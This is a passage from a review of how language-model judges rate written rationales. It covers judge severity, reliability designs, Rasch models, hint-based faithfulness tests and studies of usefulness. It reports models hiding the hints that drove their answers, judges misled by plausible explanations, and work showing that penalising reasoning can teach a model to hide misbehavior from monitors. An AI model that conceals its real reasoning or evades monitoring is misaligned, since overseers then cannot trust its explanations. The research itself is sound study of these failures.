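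| Prompts × models × runs | Scores per message | Reliability for ranking | Reliability for absolute levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 × 1 | 1 | .74 | .67 |
| 1 × 1 × 5 | 5 | .78 | .71 |
| 4 × 1 × 1 | 4 | .84 | .78 |
| 1 × 3 × 1 | 3 | .87 | .82 |
| 2 × 2 × 1 | 4 | .88 | .84 |
| 4 × 3 × 1 | 12 | .93 | .90 |
| 4 × 3 × 5 | 60 | .94 | .91 |

Running one configuration five times costs more than running each of two prompts once on each of two models, and it improves the ranking much less. The design with 60 scores per message is only slightly better than the one with 12.

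Kishore chose the variances that generated the data, so the example illustrates the arithmetic but is no evidence about how large these effects are in real judges. It does show that some of these effects are hard to estimate. With only three models, the 95% confidence interval for the variance in model severity runs from 0.020 to 4.136. A real study with three judges would provide very little information about how much judges in general differ in severity.

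The answer also depends on how far the researcher wants to generalize. If the three models stand for all competent models, their disagreements are error. If the researcher only wants the average rating from these three models, their individual rating tendencies become part of what the score measures, and the reliability of the 12-score design rises from .93 to .98. Both figures are legitimate, but .98 supports a claim about these three models only.

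Kishore also planted a bias in the data to show what the method misses. All three models give longer messages higher scores than their appropriateness warrants, but the simulated human raters do not. The average of the 12 model scores still looks excellent, correlating at .88 with the average human score. The two averages are also almost equal, but only because Kishore adjusted the models' scores to make them match. The bias appears when the human scores are subtracted from the models' scores, because the difference grows by 0.23 points for every extra 9.5 words (one standard deviation).

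Generalizability theory cannot detect such a bias because every model and prompt shares it, and the theory separates only the errors on which judges differ. The bias even raises the reliability coefficient, since a shared preference for length adds to the variance between messages. This is a serious gap in a method for separating a judge's errors from a text's quality. Finding shared errors requires human scores or a direct test.

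### Twelve judges and 2,377 essays

*LLM Judges as Raters* applied these methods to real scores. Its author fixed the hypotheses before collecting data. Twelve judges from Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and Alibaba (Qwen) scored 977 practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam, on five competencies that add up to 1,000 points. Eleven of them also scored 1,400 English essays by school students. Each judge scored each essay at least three times. The study used about 110,000 requests and cost about $460, so many teams could afford to repeat it on their own texts.

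The judges differed in severity. On average, Llama 3.3 70B scored the Brazilian essays 30 points above the human reference scores, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored them 189 points below. Yet every judge's correlation with the human scores was between .47 and .56. A constant gap doesn't affect correlation, so a team that chose its judge by correlation would see little difference between these two, even though their average scores were 219 points apart.

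The human scores came from websites that correct practice essays, and nobody knows who gave them or how carefully. They are therefore a doubtful baseline, and Sonnet 4.6 may not be 189 points too strict, but the span between the judges does not depend on that baseline. The English essays provide a better comparison because two trained people scored each one. Their average scores differed by at most 1% of the scale, while the judges' averages spanned 15% to 33% of it. Eleven judges will naturally span a wider range than two people, but after the audit allowed for that, the judges' severity was still 8 to 15 times as variable as the human raters'.

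The audit divided the variance in the Brazilian scores as follows.

| Source of variance | Component | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Essays on the same topic | 13,716 | 56.7% |
| Severity of judges | 4,048 | 16.7% |
| Judges favor different essays | 3,471 | 14.3% |
| Runs | 1,877 | 7.8% |
| Essay topics | 836 | 3.5% |
| Judges favor different topics | 245 | 1.0% |

These components can go into the same formulas as the simulated ones, with essays and topics together as the thing to measure. A single run of one judge then has a reliability of .72 for ranking the essays. Five runs of that judge would raise it to .78, and one run from each of five judges to .93. For absolute scores, the three figures are .60, .64 and .88. The advice to spend money on more judges before more runs therefore also holds for real scores, at least for essays. Half of the twelve judges came from Anthropic, and a more varied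 panel might have disagreed more. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, found a similar pattern for other kinds of text. The standard deviation between three judges was two to four times as large as that over ten runs of one judge.

High reliability here does not mean that people would agree with the judges. The judges' scores correlated with human scores at about .5, although careless human scoring probably accounts for part of that low figure. On the English essays, the best judges' correlations with one trained person ranged from .51 to .69 across the four sets, while the correlations between the two trained people ranged from .62 to .77.

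The components in the table come from a single prompt. In a separate test, the judges scored some essays with a reworded rubric. The order of the judges from lenient to strict hardly changed in Portuguese (a rank correlation, Kendall's tau, of .89) but changed considerably in English (.56). Prompt wording can therefore affect how strict judges are relative to one another, and one test in one language is not enough to rule this out. The audit also examined halo, but the results depended on how it made the comparison.

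### Correcting for severity

A judge that is always 100 points too strict can be corrected by adding 100 points to its scores. The audit tested this kind of correction by comparing each judge with human scores on a small set of essays, calculating the average gap, and adjusting the judge's scores on other essays by that amount. The root-mean-square error, which counts large misses more heavily, averaged 191 points across the judges without correction, 167 after correction based on ten essays, and 160 after correction based on 100. A method that also adjusted the spread of each judge's scores reduced the average to 154.

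Correcting a judge's scores using ten essays provides most of the available gain, but even 100 essays leave most of the error in place. The correction removes the judge's average severity, but not the variation in its severity from essay to essay or the noise in the human scores. With a pass mark of 600, Amazon's Nova Lite failed 56% of all the essays when the human scores passed them. After correction on 100 essays, it wrongly failed 10% and wrongly passed 16%, so 26% were still misclassified.

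A constant correction also assumes that a judge is equally strict with good and bad texts. On the Brazilian essays, the judges seemed to be generous to weak essays and very harsh to strong ones. Some of that pattern is an illusion, because an unusually high human score is often partly due to chance, and any second rater would give the essay a lower one. The English essays allowed a fairer test because they could be sorted by one person's scores and the judges compared with another person's. The pattern held for two sets of essays, disappeared in a third, and reversed in the fourth. Where it holds, a constant correction will still leave the best texts underrated.

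Corrections go out of date as well. The audit compared five pairs of older and newer judges from the same company.

| Change of judge | Change in average score (of 1,000) |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

If a school switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between two years, its students' average score would fall by 133 points even if they wrote as well as before. The judges ran on Amazon's cloud service, so part of each change may come from the way the service ran the model. That makes little difference to users, who get different scores either way. Only eleven judges scored the English essays because the provider withdrew access to Sonnet 4 partway through the audit.

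Regular checks that score the same 20 essays with the old and new versions would detect four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time. Detecting the 19-point shift would take about 100 essays. Agreement with human scores clearly changed in four of the five cases, contrary to the audit's prediction that an update might change severity but not agreement, which would make the change hard to notice. But a change in agreement does not show whether the new version is stricter or more lenient, or by how much, so it is a poor guide to the correction.

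None of these offsets would apply to rationales. When the judges gave the same Brazilian essays one overall score instead of five separate scores, their severity changed by up to 0.79 standard deviations of the human scores. A team that wanted to correct its judge would need expert scores for its own rationales on its own rubric.

### Many-facet Rasch models

Comparing averages works when every judge has scored every text. If each judge has scored only some, a judge may look strict merely because it got the weaker texts. Many-facet Rasch models deal with this by estimating the quality of the texts and the severity of the judges together. For any two neighboring scores, such as 3 and 4, the model predicts the odds that a judge picks the higher one:

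$$\log \frac{P(\text{higher score})}{P(\text{lower score})} = \theta - \delta - \alpha - \tau$$

Here θ is the quality of the text, δ is the difficulty of the criterion, α is the severity of the judge, and τ is how hard it is to step up to that score. Suppose the text's quality is 1.2, the criterion's difficulty is 0.4 and the step is 0.3. If the judge's severity is 0, the log-odds of the higher score are 0.5, which is a 62% chance. Raising the severity to 1 lowers the log-odds to −0.5 and the chance to 38%. Software searches for the values that best fit all the scores at once, so θ estimates each text's quality with the judges' severity taken out. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) fits a model of this kind to ratings of summaries, separately for human and language-model judges.

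A judge's severity varies with the question and the content being judged, although the adjustment assumes it is constant. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) had nine language models answer ten questions about how hateful thousands of social media comments were. A scale built from the models' answers ranked the comments much as a scale built from people's answers did (rank correlation .916). But in 30 of the 90 combinations of model and question, and 82 of the 126 combinations of model and target group, the model was stricter or more lenient than its overall severity predicted. All nine models, for instance, rated comments about Muslims as more hateful than their overall severity predicted. Reversing the order of the questions also significantly changed the severity of four models, so the order of criteria could affect scores when a judge rates several in one request.

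Researchers can add a term to the formula for each of these effects if they think to look for them. The statistical model can also reveal a badly built scale. On the question about violence, the nine models agreed quite well (Krippendorff's alpha of .758), but the fitted steps between the answer options were out of order, so a higher option did not reliably mean more of the quality being measured. Rating hate speech is very different from rating rationales, but a rubric's anchors could fail in the same way.

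Kishore recommends using generalizability theory to plan how many judges and prompts a study needs, and Rasch models to find and adjust problematic individual judges. But Rasch models assume some randomness in a rater's scores, and judges at a low temperature may have almost none.

### Averages over many texts

Often nobody needs a score for each rationale. A company choosing between two models may only want to know which one writes better rationales on average. Averaging over thousands of texts does not remove the error from a judge's severity, because the judge is equally severe on all of them.

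In one test from *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026), three judges classed 141 responses to risky requests as safe or unsafe, using several prompts. Differences between the judges' averages made up 43.8% of the variance in the estimated safety rate, and disagreements between judges about particular responses added 16.7%. Prompt wording by itself contributed less than 0.5%. The usual standard error includes only the variation between texts. In Messing's tests on safety and political ideology, it was 53% to 70% smaller than one that also included variation from judges and prompts.

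Collecting more texts can make a confidence interval less likely to contain the true result. Messing took 4,676 pairs of chatbot answers and treated the average over three judges and five prompts as the true result. A 95% confidence interval from one judge and one prompt should contain that result 95% of the time. With 100 pairs it came reasonably close, but with 2,000 pairs it did so only 78% of the time. The average from one judge and one prompt was slightly off to begin with, and the extra pairs narrowed the interval around it.

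Adding judges helped at a moderate cost. In the safety test, three judges with three prompts each would cut the standard error by 49% compared with one judge and one prompt, at nine times the cost. Going up to five prompts and eight runs would cut it by only another 5%, at 120 times the original cost. Prompt wording mattered less in Messing's results than in Kishore's simulations. Both recommend measuring the components in one's own setting, and Messing suggests doing so with a small pilot study.

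*Ask Which, Not How Good* turns the problem into a formula for comparing systems, here chatbots with particular instructions. With one judge and an unlimited number of questions, the reliability of the comparison can never exceed

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{s}}{\sigma^2_{s} + \sigma^2_{sj}}$$

where the first variance is between systems and the other reflects the judges' preferences for particular systems. The number of questions does not appear in it. For 42 systems answering questions from MT-Bench, a well-known chatbot test, this ceiling was .60 across nine judges. Leaving out a weak judge, an outdated one and a duplicate raised it to .80. Any such figure therefore depends on which judges the researcher regards as acceptable, and published studies rarely state that.

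The same study largely avoided the problem by having judges choose the better of two answers instead of scoring one at a time. The judges then hardly differed in which systems they favored, and the ceiling rose to about .99. However, the comparison covered only 11 systems. The judges also showed a new order bias, with a system winning 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first, so each pair has to be judged in both orders. Pairwise choices also don't provide the rubric's separate scores for each criterion, which many people want when rating rationales.

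### Whether rankings survive

Rubric designers have a good reply to much of this. They often want a ranking rather than an absolute score, and a judge that takes 100 points off everything doesn't change the ranking. On this view, severity is a problem for schools with pass marks but matters little to a company that wants to pick the best of twelve models.

*LLM Judges as Raters* offers some support, although its author expected the opposite result. The paper ranked judges by their agreement with human scores, using a form of kappa that penalizes large disagreements more. It then estimated each judge's severity on half of the essays, removed it from the scores on the other half, and ranked the judges again. Sixteen pairs of judges changed places, but the largest reversal was 0.029, and chance alone could have produced reversals of up to 0.107. So severity probably does not mislead people much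 about which judge to choose. However, the test could have missed any reversal smaller than about 0.11, and it did not rank the essays.

Stronger support comes from legal reasoning, which is much closer to rationales. In *BenGER*, Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2026) had 12 models write solutions to German law exam cases, which had to state the rule, define its terms and apply them to the facts before reaching a conclusion. A judge scored the solutions on ten criteria worth 100 points in total, and five more judges scored them as a check. The six judges differed in strictness, but each of the five ranked the 12 models almost exactly as the main judge did, with rank correlations from .92 to .97. The models' average scores ran from 38 to 69, so most of the gaps between them were wide enough that some disagreement among judges would not change the order.

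When the gaps between models are smaller, their order depends on the judge. In *ValueBlindBench*, Chang, Zhu and Chen (2026) studied actual rationales that four models wrote to explain 1,000 trading decisions based on cryptocurrency prices. Three judges scored the rationales from 1 to 5 on six criteria. All three put Claude Sonnet 4.6 first, and it stayed first when Claude's own scores were left out. But the judges disagreed about the order of the other three models, whose averages were less than 0.03 points apart, and rank correlations between the judges' orderings fell as low as 0.2. Repeating the scoring would not have revealed this disagreement, since differences between runs made up only about 1% of the variance in the scores of the one judge that Chang and colleagues ran more than once.

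All three judges also gave short rationales low scores, which could affect the ranking even when the judges agree. Chang and colleagues wrote 50 correct rationales of no more than 60 tokens. These averaged 1.54, while the models' own rationales averaged 4.35 and 50 long, confident, wrong ones averaged 1.44. Some of the penalty may be fair, because one criterion was the handling of uncertainty and the short rationales contained no hedging. But 84% of Gemini's rationales and none of Claude's were under 60 tokens, so part of Claude's lead may come from writing more.

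## The view that rating the text cannot show faithfulness or usefulness

Suppose two shops use different models to decide refunds. Both models receive the message about the leaking kettle, in which the customer now also threatens to leave a bad review, and both approve the refund with the same three sentences about the policy. The first model would have refused if the kettle had worked, while the second approves every customer who makes a threat. The rationale is therefore faithful in the first shop and unfaithful in the second, but a rater who sees only the text has to give both the same score, apart from noise. More runs, more judges or a correction for severity would not help, because every rater would read the same words.

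Critics of text rating argue that raters cannot judge faithfulness from the text alone, because it also depends on the process behind the answer. Jacovi and Goldberg add that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. For the same reason, no expert can supply reference scores for faithfulness. They conclude that human judgments of an explanation's quality measure plausibility and should not be used to test faithfulness. Their 2020 paper was about human raters, but a judge model that reads the same text is no better able to judge faithfulness.

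They also warn against using correct answers in such a test, since those reflect what the model should have done. At the second shop, for example, the unfaithful rationale averaged 7.5. A faithful one would say that the customer threatened a bad review and that this was enough, but it would score 0 for completeness on the shop's rubric because it leaves out the rule on faulty goods.

How much this matters depends on who relies on the rationale. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a court that consults a model about whether a defendant will reoffend. If the court takes the explanation for the model's real reasoning, a convincing but unfaithful one may be the worst possible outcome.

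The argument proves that a score cannot settle whether a particular rationale is faithful, but scores may still carry some information about faithfulness. If unfaithful rationales tended to be vaguer than faithful ones, for example, a low clarity score would be a useful warning. Checking whether they are vaguer requires a measure of faithfulness that does not come from reading the text.

### Testing a rationale against the model's behavior

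*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) requires that any such measure be able to prove an explanation wrong. The paper cites earlier work on methods that gave the same explanation even after researchers had randomized the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, so those explanations could not have been about the model. A rubric score has a similar weakness, because the same text would get the same score if a different model were behind it.

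An intervention test meets the condition. The researcher changes something in the input, sees whether the answer changes, and checks whether the rationale mentions what changed it. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025) describes a common version, in which the researcher inserts a word. A later version measures the correlation between a word's effect on the prediction and its appearance in the explanation.

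Single words are a crude unit for many decisions. Matton (2025, *Walk the Talk?*) used a language model to rewrite whole concepts in a question, then compared the concepts that had changed the answers with those the explanations implied were influential. Some explanations on a social bias task hid the influence of the bias, and some on medical questions were misleading about which evidence had affected the decision.

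Most tests of written reasoning plant a hint instead. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) credits Turpin and colleagues with introducing this approach in 2023. They added cues to prompts, such as a pattern in the position of the answers or an answer attributed to an authority. The cues systematically influenced the models' answers, but the reasoning did not mention them.

In 2025, Anthropic applied the idea to reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before answering. Its researchers added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions. Young reports that when a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. The unfaithful chains of thought were longer than the faithful ones, so a rubric that rewards thoroughness might well give them higher scores.

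Both of those models are now old. Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models with 498 questions and 41,832 runs, and found acknowledgment rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. A keyword search found that the models acknowledged the hint in about 87.5% of their thinking text, compared with 28.6% of their answer text. Some of the gap may be because answers are shorter. But the answer text is what most users see, and it is closer to the kind of rationale people usually rate.

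The third step of the test still requires somebody to read the text. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) applied three methods to the same 10,276 cases in which a hint had changed the answer. The first was a keyword search. The second used the same search, followed by a panel of three models for the cases it missed. In the third, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the hint had served as a reason for the answer.

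| Model | Keyword search | Search plus panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91.6% | 94.8% | 74.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 97.5% | 98.9% | 68.3% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 66.5% | 71.9% | 81.0% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 26.5% | 37.1% | 39.7% |
| All 12 models | 74.4% | 82.6% | 69.7% |

The choice of method moved Qwen3.5-27B from first place to seventh. The methods disagreed most over sycophancy hints, such as a remark that a professor favors an answer. The panel method counted 97.3% of these as acknowledged, and Sonnet counted 53.9%. A model can mention the professor's opinion without admitting that it followed it. Intervention tests therefore still have the problems of text rating, although the rater has a much narrower question to answer and the tests establish independently that the hint mattered.

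Some researchers think hint tests are too harsh. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. A hint may lead a model to reconsider an option and find a sound argument for it, and that argument may then be part of how the model reached its answer. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) expresses doubt that models' explanations of themselves are faithful, but argues that changing the input, as hint tests do, is a poor way to find out, partly because merely asking for an explanation can affect how well a model answers.

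Removing one thing at a time can also mislead. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that some tests assume that the parts of an input contribute independently. Suppose a third shop's model approves a refund if there is either a leak or a threat. When an input contains both, the model still approves after either one is deleted, so the researcher would wrongly conclude that neither mattered.

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning on standard benchmarks without planted hints. This matters because few real prompts contain such hints, so tests that use them might exaggerate the problem. One sign of unfaithfulness was that a model gave the same answer to two contradictory questions and argued for it differently each time. For example, a model might answer "yes" when asked whether one river is longer than another, and "yes" again when asked the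 reverse. Reasoning models did better than others but were not entirely faithful.

None of this means that most rationales are unfaithful. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested whether a model's explanations help other models predict its behavior, and found that on average they do. It counted an explanation as highly misleading if every predicting model that used it was wrong, which was true of about 7% of explanations from frontier models and about 15% of those from two very small models. These figures are encouraging and fit Jacovi and Goldberg's advice to measure faithfulness in degrees. But the critics' complaint is that a rater cannot tell which explanations are misleading.

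### Rubrics with a criterion called "faithfulness"

A rubric designer could add faithfulness as a criterion. The judge prompt in *Distributional Semantics Tracing* (2025) scores it from 0 to 10 and defines it as matching the model's behavior rather than telling a persuasive story. But up to 4 of the 10 points are for describing a plausible internal reason, and a well-written story would earn those.

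Other rubrics use "faithfulness" to mean something other than whether the reasoning produced the answer. In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026), it means closeness to a source text. The judge marked down interpretations that went beyond the literal wording, even when people considered them accurate. *C2-Faith* (2026) uses it for reasoning that is logically sound and complete. It tests whether judges detect a step that has been replaced with one that does not follow, or steps that have been deleted. A judge can look for these faults in the text, but reasoning without them may not have produced the answer.

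The best evidence that judges may detect more than this comes from Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*. They used a benchmark of models' reasoning that people had labeled as faithful or unfaithful. GPT-4o-mini scored 1,303 examples for unfaithfulness from 0 to 100, without seeing the correct answers. They measured success by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen unfaithful example scores higher than a randomly chosen faithful one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

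| Method | Examples | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | All | 0.782 |
| Knowing only whether the answer was wrong | All | 0.703 |
| Judge | Correct answers | 0.830 |
| Judge | Wrong answers | 0.679 |

About 69% of the examples that people labeled unfaithful had wrong answers, so detecting wrong answers explains part of the judge's success. It cannot explain all of it, because the judge also did better than chance on correct and wrong answers separately.

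Jacovi and Goldberg would object that the labels are themselves human judgments, so the study compares one reader's impression with another's. The study also tested an intervention measure, which removes one reasoning step at a time and records how much the probability of the final answer changes, on the assumption that an answer should depend on the reasoning behind it. On a subset of 633 examples, its AUROC was 0.349, so it usually ranked examples in the opposite order to the labels.

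That result probably counts against the step-removal measure more than against the labels. Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model that has solved a problem can reconstruct a missing step, while a rationalization depends closely on each of its parts. The measure also gave reversed results on a separate set of examples in which hints were known to have changed the answers. The researchers trained simple classifiers on models' internal activity in such examples, and in some settings the classifiers could also pick out the reasoning that people had labeled unfaithful. People's labels may therefore capture something about the process, at least for some models.

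But in some cases, nothing in the text shows a reader that the rationale is unfaithful. In one of the paper's examples, Llama 3.1 8B chose option E on a mathematics problem. When given a hint toward the correct answer, B, it wrote a coherent derivation of B and never mentioned the hint. Angdembay and colleagues say the text is indistinguishable from genuine reasoning.

A judge's comments on its own scores are also rationales. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) investigates whether judges of summaries write these comments to fit scores they have already chosen.

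### Convincing reasons for wrong answers

Plausibility can also interfere with ratings of correctness. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 14 judges to rate answers to questions about images. Each judge saw the image, the question and the answer, and chose one of four verdicts from "definitely incorrect" to "definitely correct". The answers stayed the same, but their accompanying explanations varied. In the main set, 96 answers were wrong and 84 were right.

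| What came with the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Chain of thought | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| Deliberately persuasive argument | 29.9% | 12.6% |

A plain justification misled the judges about as much as a persuasive argument did. Cai and colleagues tested 41 persuasion techniques and found no correlation between how rhetorical a technique was and how much it reduced the judges' rejection of wrong answers.

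The explanations may have made the judges worse at telling right from wrong, or simply more willing to say yes. Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, separates these possibilities:

$$d' = z(W) - z(R), \qquad c = \tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(W) + z(R)]$$

*W* is the share of wrong answers that the judge rejects, *R* is the share of right answers that it rejects, and *z* converts a share into a position on the normal curve. A higher *d′* means the judge discriminates better, and a lower *c* means it is more willing to accept answers. With the average rates in the table, a plain justification lowers *c* from −0.46 to −0.84, while *d′* changes little, from 0.54 to 0.61. The study's analysis of individual judges also showed that, on average, they became more willing to accept answers, with no clear change in their ability to discriminate.

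This kind of error is easy to overlook because the judges' overall accuracy fell by less than 2 percentage points, from 58.3% to between 56.4% and 56.7%. The drop was small because they also accepted more of the right answers. Even when a judge had called an answer definitely incorrect, a plausible explanation led it to accept the same answer 36% to 39% of the time, compared with 10% for an explanation that gave no specific support.

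The effect differed widely between judges. The eight open-weight models rejected wrong answers about 20 percentage points less often when they saw an explanation. Four of the six commercial models had smaller drops, and the other two, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers with an explanation than without one, although Luna was misled on a separate dataset. The judges were rating answers about images rather than scoring rationales on a rubric, so the size of the effect may not carry over. But scoring a rationale's accuracy requires the same kind of check, because the judge has to compare a fluent text with the facts.

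Fluency seems to matter for text-only questions too. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) inserted four true statements into models' reasoning about factual questions. The statements broke the flow, and both strong and weak judges became more likely to reject the answer. Strong judges were otherwise harder to mislead than weak ones.

### Ratings and usefulness

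Usefulness is easier to test than faithfulness because researchers can observe what readers do with an explanation. They can then check whether the explanations people rate highly are the ones that help them.

In one experiment from *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) showed people photographs of meals and asked whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients. A simulated AI system recommended an answer and was right 75% of the time. It explained some recommendations by listing the main ingredients and others by showing four similar meals. The 65 people who received explanations saw both kinds.

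| | Ingredient lists | Similar meals |
|---|---|---|
| Average trust, from 1 to 5 | 3.68 | 3.44 |
| People who found this kind more helpful | 68% | 32% |
| Correct decisions when the AI was right | 81% | 78% |
| Correct decisions when the AI was wrong | 48% | 63% |

A designer who relied on the ratings would have chosen the ingredient lists, and people would have missed more of the system's errors. Buçinca and colleagues repeated the experiment and got the same main results. The preference reversed when they asked other people to predict the system's recommendation instead of making their own decision, so the ratings also depended on the raters' task. The explanations in this study were simple displays, and the ratings were overall impressions rather than scores for separate criteria.

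Joshi, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Are Machine Rationales (Not) Useful to Humans?*, tested directly whether language models' rationales help people answer questions. People answered a question, read a model's rationale, and answered again. Five people saw each question, and the study used their majority answer. The rationales came from GPT-3 and two smaller models, and current models far surpass all three.

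| Majority answer | StrategyQA questions | OBQA questions |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong before the rationale, right after | 17.8% | 15.3% |
| Right both times | 47.2% | 29.9% |
| Wrong after the rationale | 35.0% | 54.9% |

Joshi and colleagues count only the first row as useful. This standard is strict, because people who were already right had no answer to correct, but the last row is discouraging by any standard.

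They also had people rate the StrategyQA rationales on eight properties that rubrics often include, such as grammar, factual accuracy, support for the answer and new information. No property or pair of properties was enough to predict usefulness, and a combination of most of them had only a weak positive link with it. One rationale placed the start of the Harlem Renaissance in the late 1600s, more than two centuries too early, and Al Capone's birth in 1888 instead of 1899. It would rightly score low on a rubric's accuracy criterion, but it still helped people reach the right answer, that Capone could have read the movement's works.

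The researchers came closer to measuring usefulness by giving the rationales to a second language model and checking whether they helped it answer similar questions. The result had an association of 0.227 with usefulness to people, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.035 for whether the first model had answered correctly. Both figures are low, but the comparison suggests that trying a rationale out is better than inferring its usefulness from other qualities.

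*Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether rationales help readers catch a model's mistakes. Nineteen undergraduates judged whether answers to competition mathematics problems were correct. The experiment gave no sign that the model's justifications helped. Students were right 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the justification. Each student judged eight answers in each condition, so the difference is about four judgments out of 152, which could easily be chance.

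Three judge models benefited much more. When they could not reason first, their accuracy rose from 55.0% without the justification to 84.8% with it. Judges that could reason first reached 85.0% from the answer alone. A justification may mainly help a reader who could not check the answer independently.

Zhu and colleagues then used judge models to compare justifications from seven models. A judge that accepts every answer from a usually correct model would look accurate, so they divide the answers into four groups, according to whether the answer is right and whether a judge assesses it correctly without the justification. They measure the judges' accuracy with the justification in each group and average the four results, so accepting every answer scores 0.5.

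On all five benchmarks, the most accurate models tended to have the lowest scores. This may be partly unavoidable, since a strong model's remaining mistakes are likely to be on hard questions, where errors are difficult to spot. Training may also play a part. After one model was trained on people's preferences between responses, judges who saw its justifications caught 60.2% of the wrong grade-school arithmetic answers they had missed without the justifications, down from 71.7% before that training. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the training made wrong answers sound more convincing. Rewriting the justifications in a different style did not help, but adding information from fact-checking or from the model's other attempts did.

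### What a rater can read from the text

Supporters of rubric scoring can accept much of this and still defend their work, because many of the qualities they score are properties of the text. A shop that wants clear and complete explanations for its customers may not need to know how its model reached a decision. In *Trait and Consistency Evaluation*, Brom, Di Oliveira and Weigang (2026) had a panel of judges score, from 0 to 10, the depth of models' reasoning on multiple-choice tests, and found that 17.8% of correct answers lacked adequate justification. That finding is useful for assessing the explanations, even though a thin explanation does not show that the model's reasoning was thin.

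In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) want to know whether a person who reads a model's chain of thought could detect dangerous plans. They regard faithfulness as impossible to measure directly, so they have a judge score two other qualities from 0 to 4. Legibility is whether the user can follow the reasoning, and coverage is whether the text contains all the steps needed to reach the answer.

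| Reasoning before the correct answer, 5 | Legibility | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Full derivation from the Pythagorean theorem | 4 | 4 |
| The same derivation in German, for an English question | 0 | 4 |
| All the arithmetic, but no mention of the theorem | 4 | 3 |
| Only the last step, the square root of 25 | 4 | 2 |
| Full derivation, then a change of mind in favor of an invented law | 4 | 4 |

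The last row follows from the rubric's purpose, though it may look odd. A person looking for bad reasoning needs that reasoning to be present and readable, even if other parts of the text contradict it.

To check the judge, the researchers damaged good chains of thought by encoding them, replacing words with nonsense or deleting paragraphs, and the scores fell as they should. They then scored five models' correct answers to difficult questions. Legibility ranged from 97.3% to 99.9% of the maximum score, and coverage from 95.3% to 99.4%. Because these scores are so close to the maximum, the rubric can reveal a future decline but hardly distinguishes current models. A second judge scored everything five times, and its averages had standard deviations of at most 0.34 percentage points. But it gave one model an average legibility score of 93.6%, while the first judge gave 97.3%. As with the essay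 scores, changing the judge made more difference than repeating the scoring.

High scores do not show that the reasoning is faithful, and Emmons and colleagues do not claim that they do. They argue only that if a task is too difficult for a model to solve without writing out its reasoning, the written steps must have contributed to the solution. They therefore score only difficult tasks that the model got right. On easy tasks, the text may be a rationalization that played no part in the answer. The refund decision is easy in this sense. A coverage score of 4 for the kettle rationale would show that the policy supports the refund, but not whether the threat determined the decision.

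A rating of the text is weaker evidence of how a model reasoned if the model can solve a difficult problem without writing much down. Emmons and colleagues found cases in which a model seemed to hide a guess at a crucial step, or claimed to remember a step from a textbook. The rating also depends on the judge's abilities, because the judge decides which steps a text can safely skip. A multiple-choice answer receives full marks for coverage if the model says it guessed at random, even though that could be false. The researchers accept this loophole because their rubric measures how models reason by default. They recommend separate tests for models that try to evade monitoring.

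Scoring only correct answers may flatter a model too. Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, studied this choice in intervention tests. They edited arithmetic problems and checked whether the model's answer changed as it should. The gap between the result for correctly answered problems and the result for all problems is

$$\Delta = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(A, C)}{P(C = 1)}$$

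where *C* is 1 if the original answer was correct, *A* is 1 if the model responded properly to the edit, and Cov is their covariance, which is positive if the two tend to occur together. Suppose a model gets 80% of problems right and responds properly on 60% of those but only 40% of the rest. Its rate on all problems is 56%, so counting only correct answers raises it by 4 points. In the main experiment, with 1,000 problems, the gap was 7.4 points. Pan and Pan attribute 42.8% of it to variation in how many operations the problems involved. They did not measure legibility or coverage, but those scores could rise in the same way if models explain themselves worse when they fail. Emmons and colleagues say that models sometimes do, which is one reason they leave wrong answers out.

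Emmons and colleagues also advise against training models on these scores, because a measure tends to lose its value once it becomes a target. Pan and Pan cite 2025 work by Baker and colleagues at OpenAI, who found that penalizing a model for what it writes in its reasoning can teach it to hide its misbehavior rather than stop. Anyone who rated only the written reasoning could then wrongly conclude that the model had improved.

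## The view that disagreement between raters is information

A man who takes ramipril and a water tablet for high blood pressure asks a language model whether he can use ibuprofen for back pain. The model advises against it and writes:

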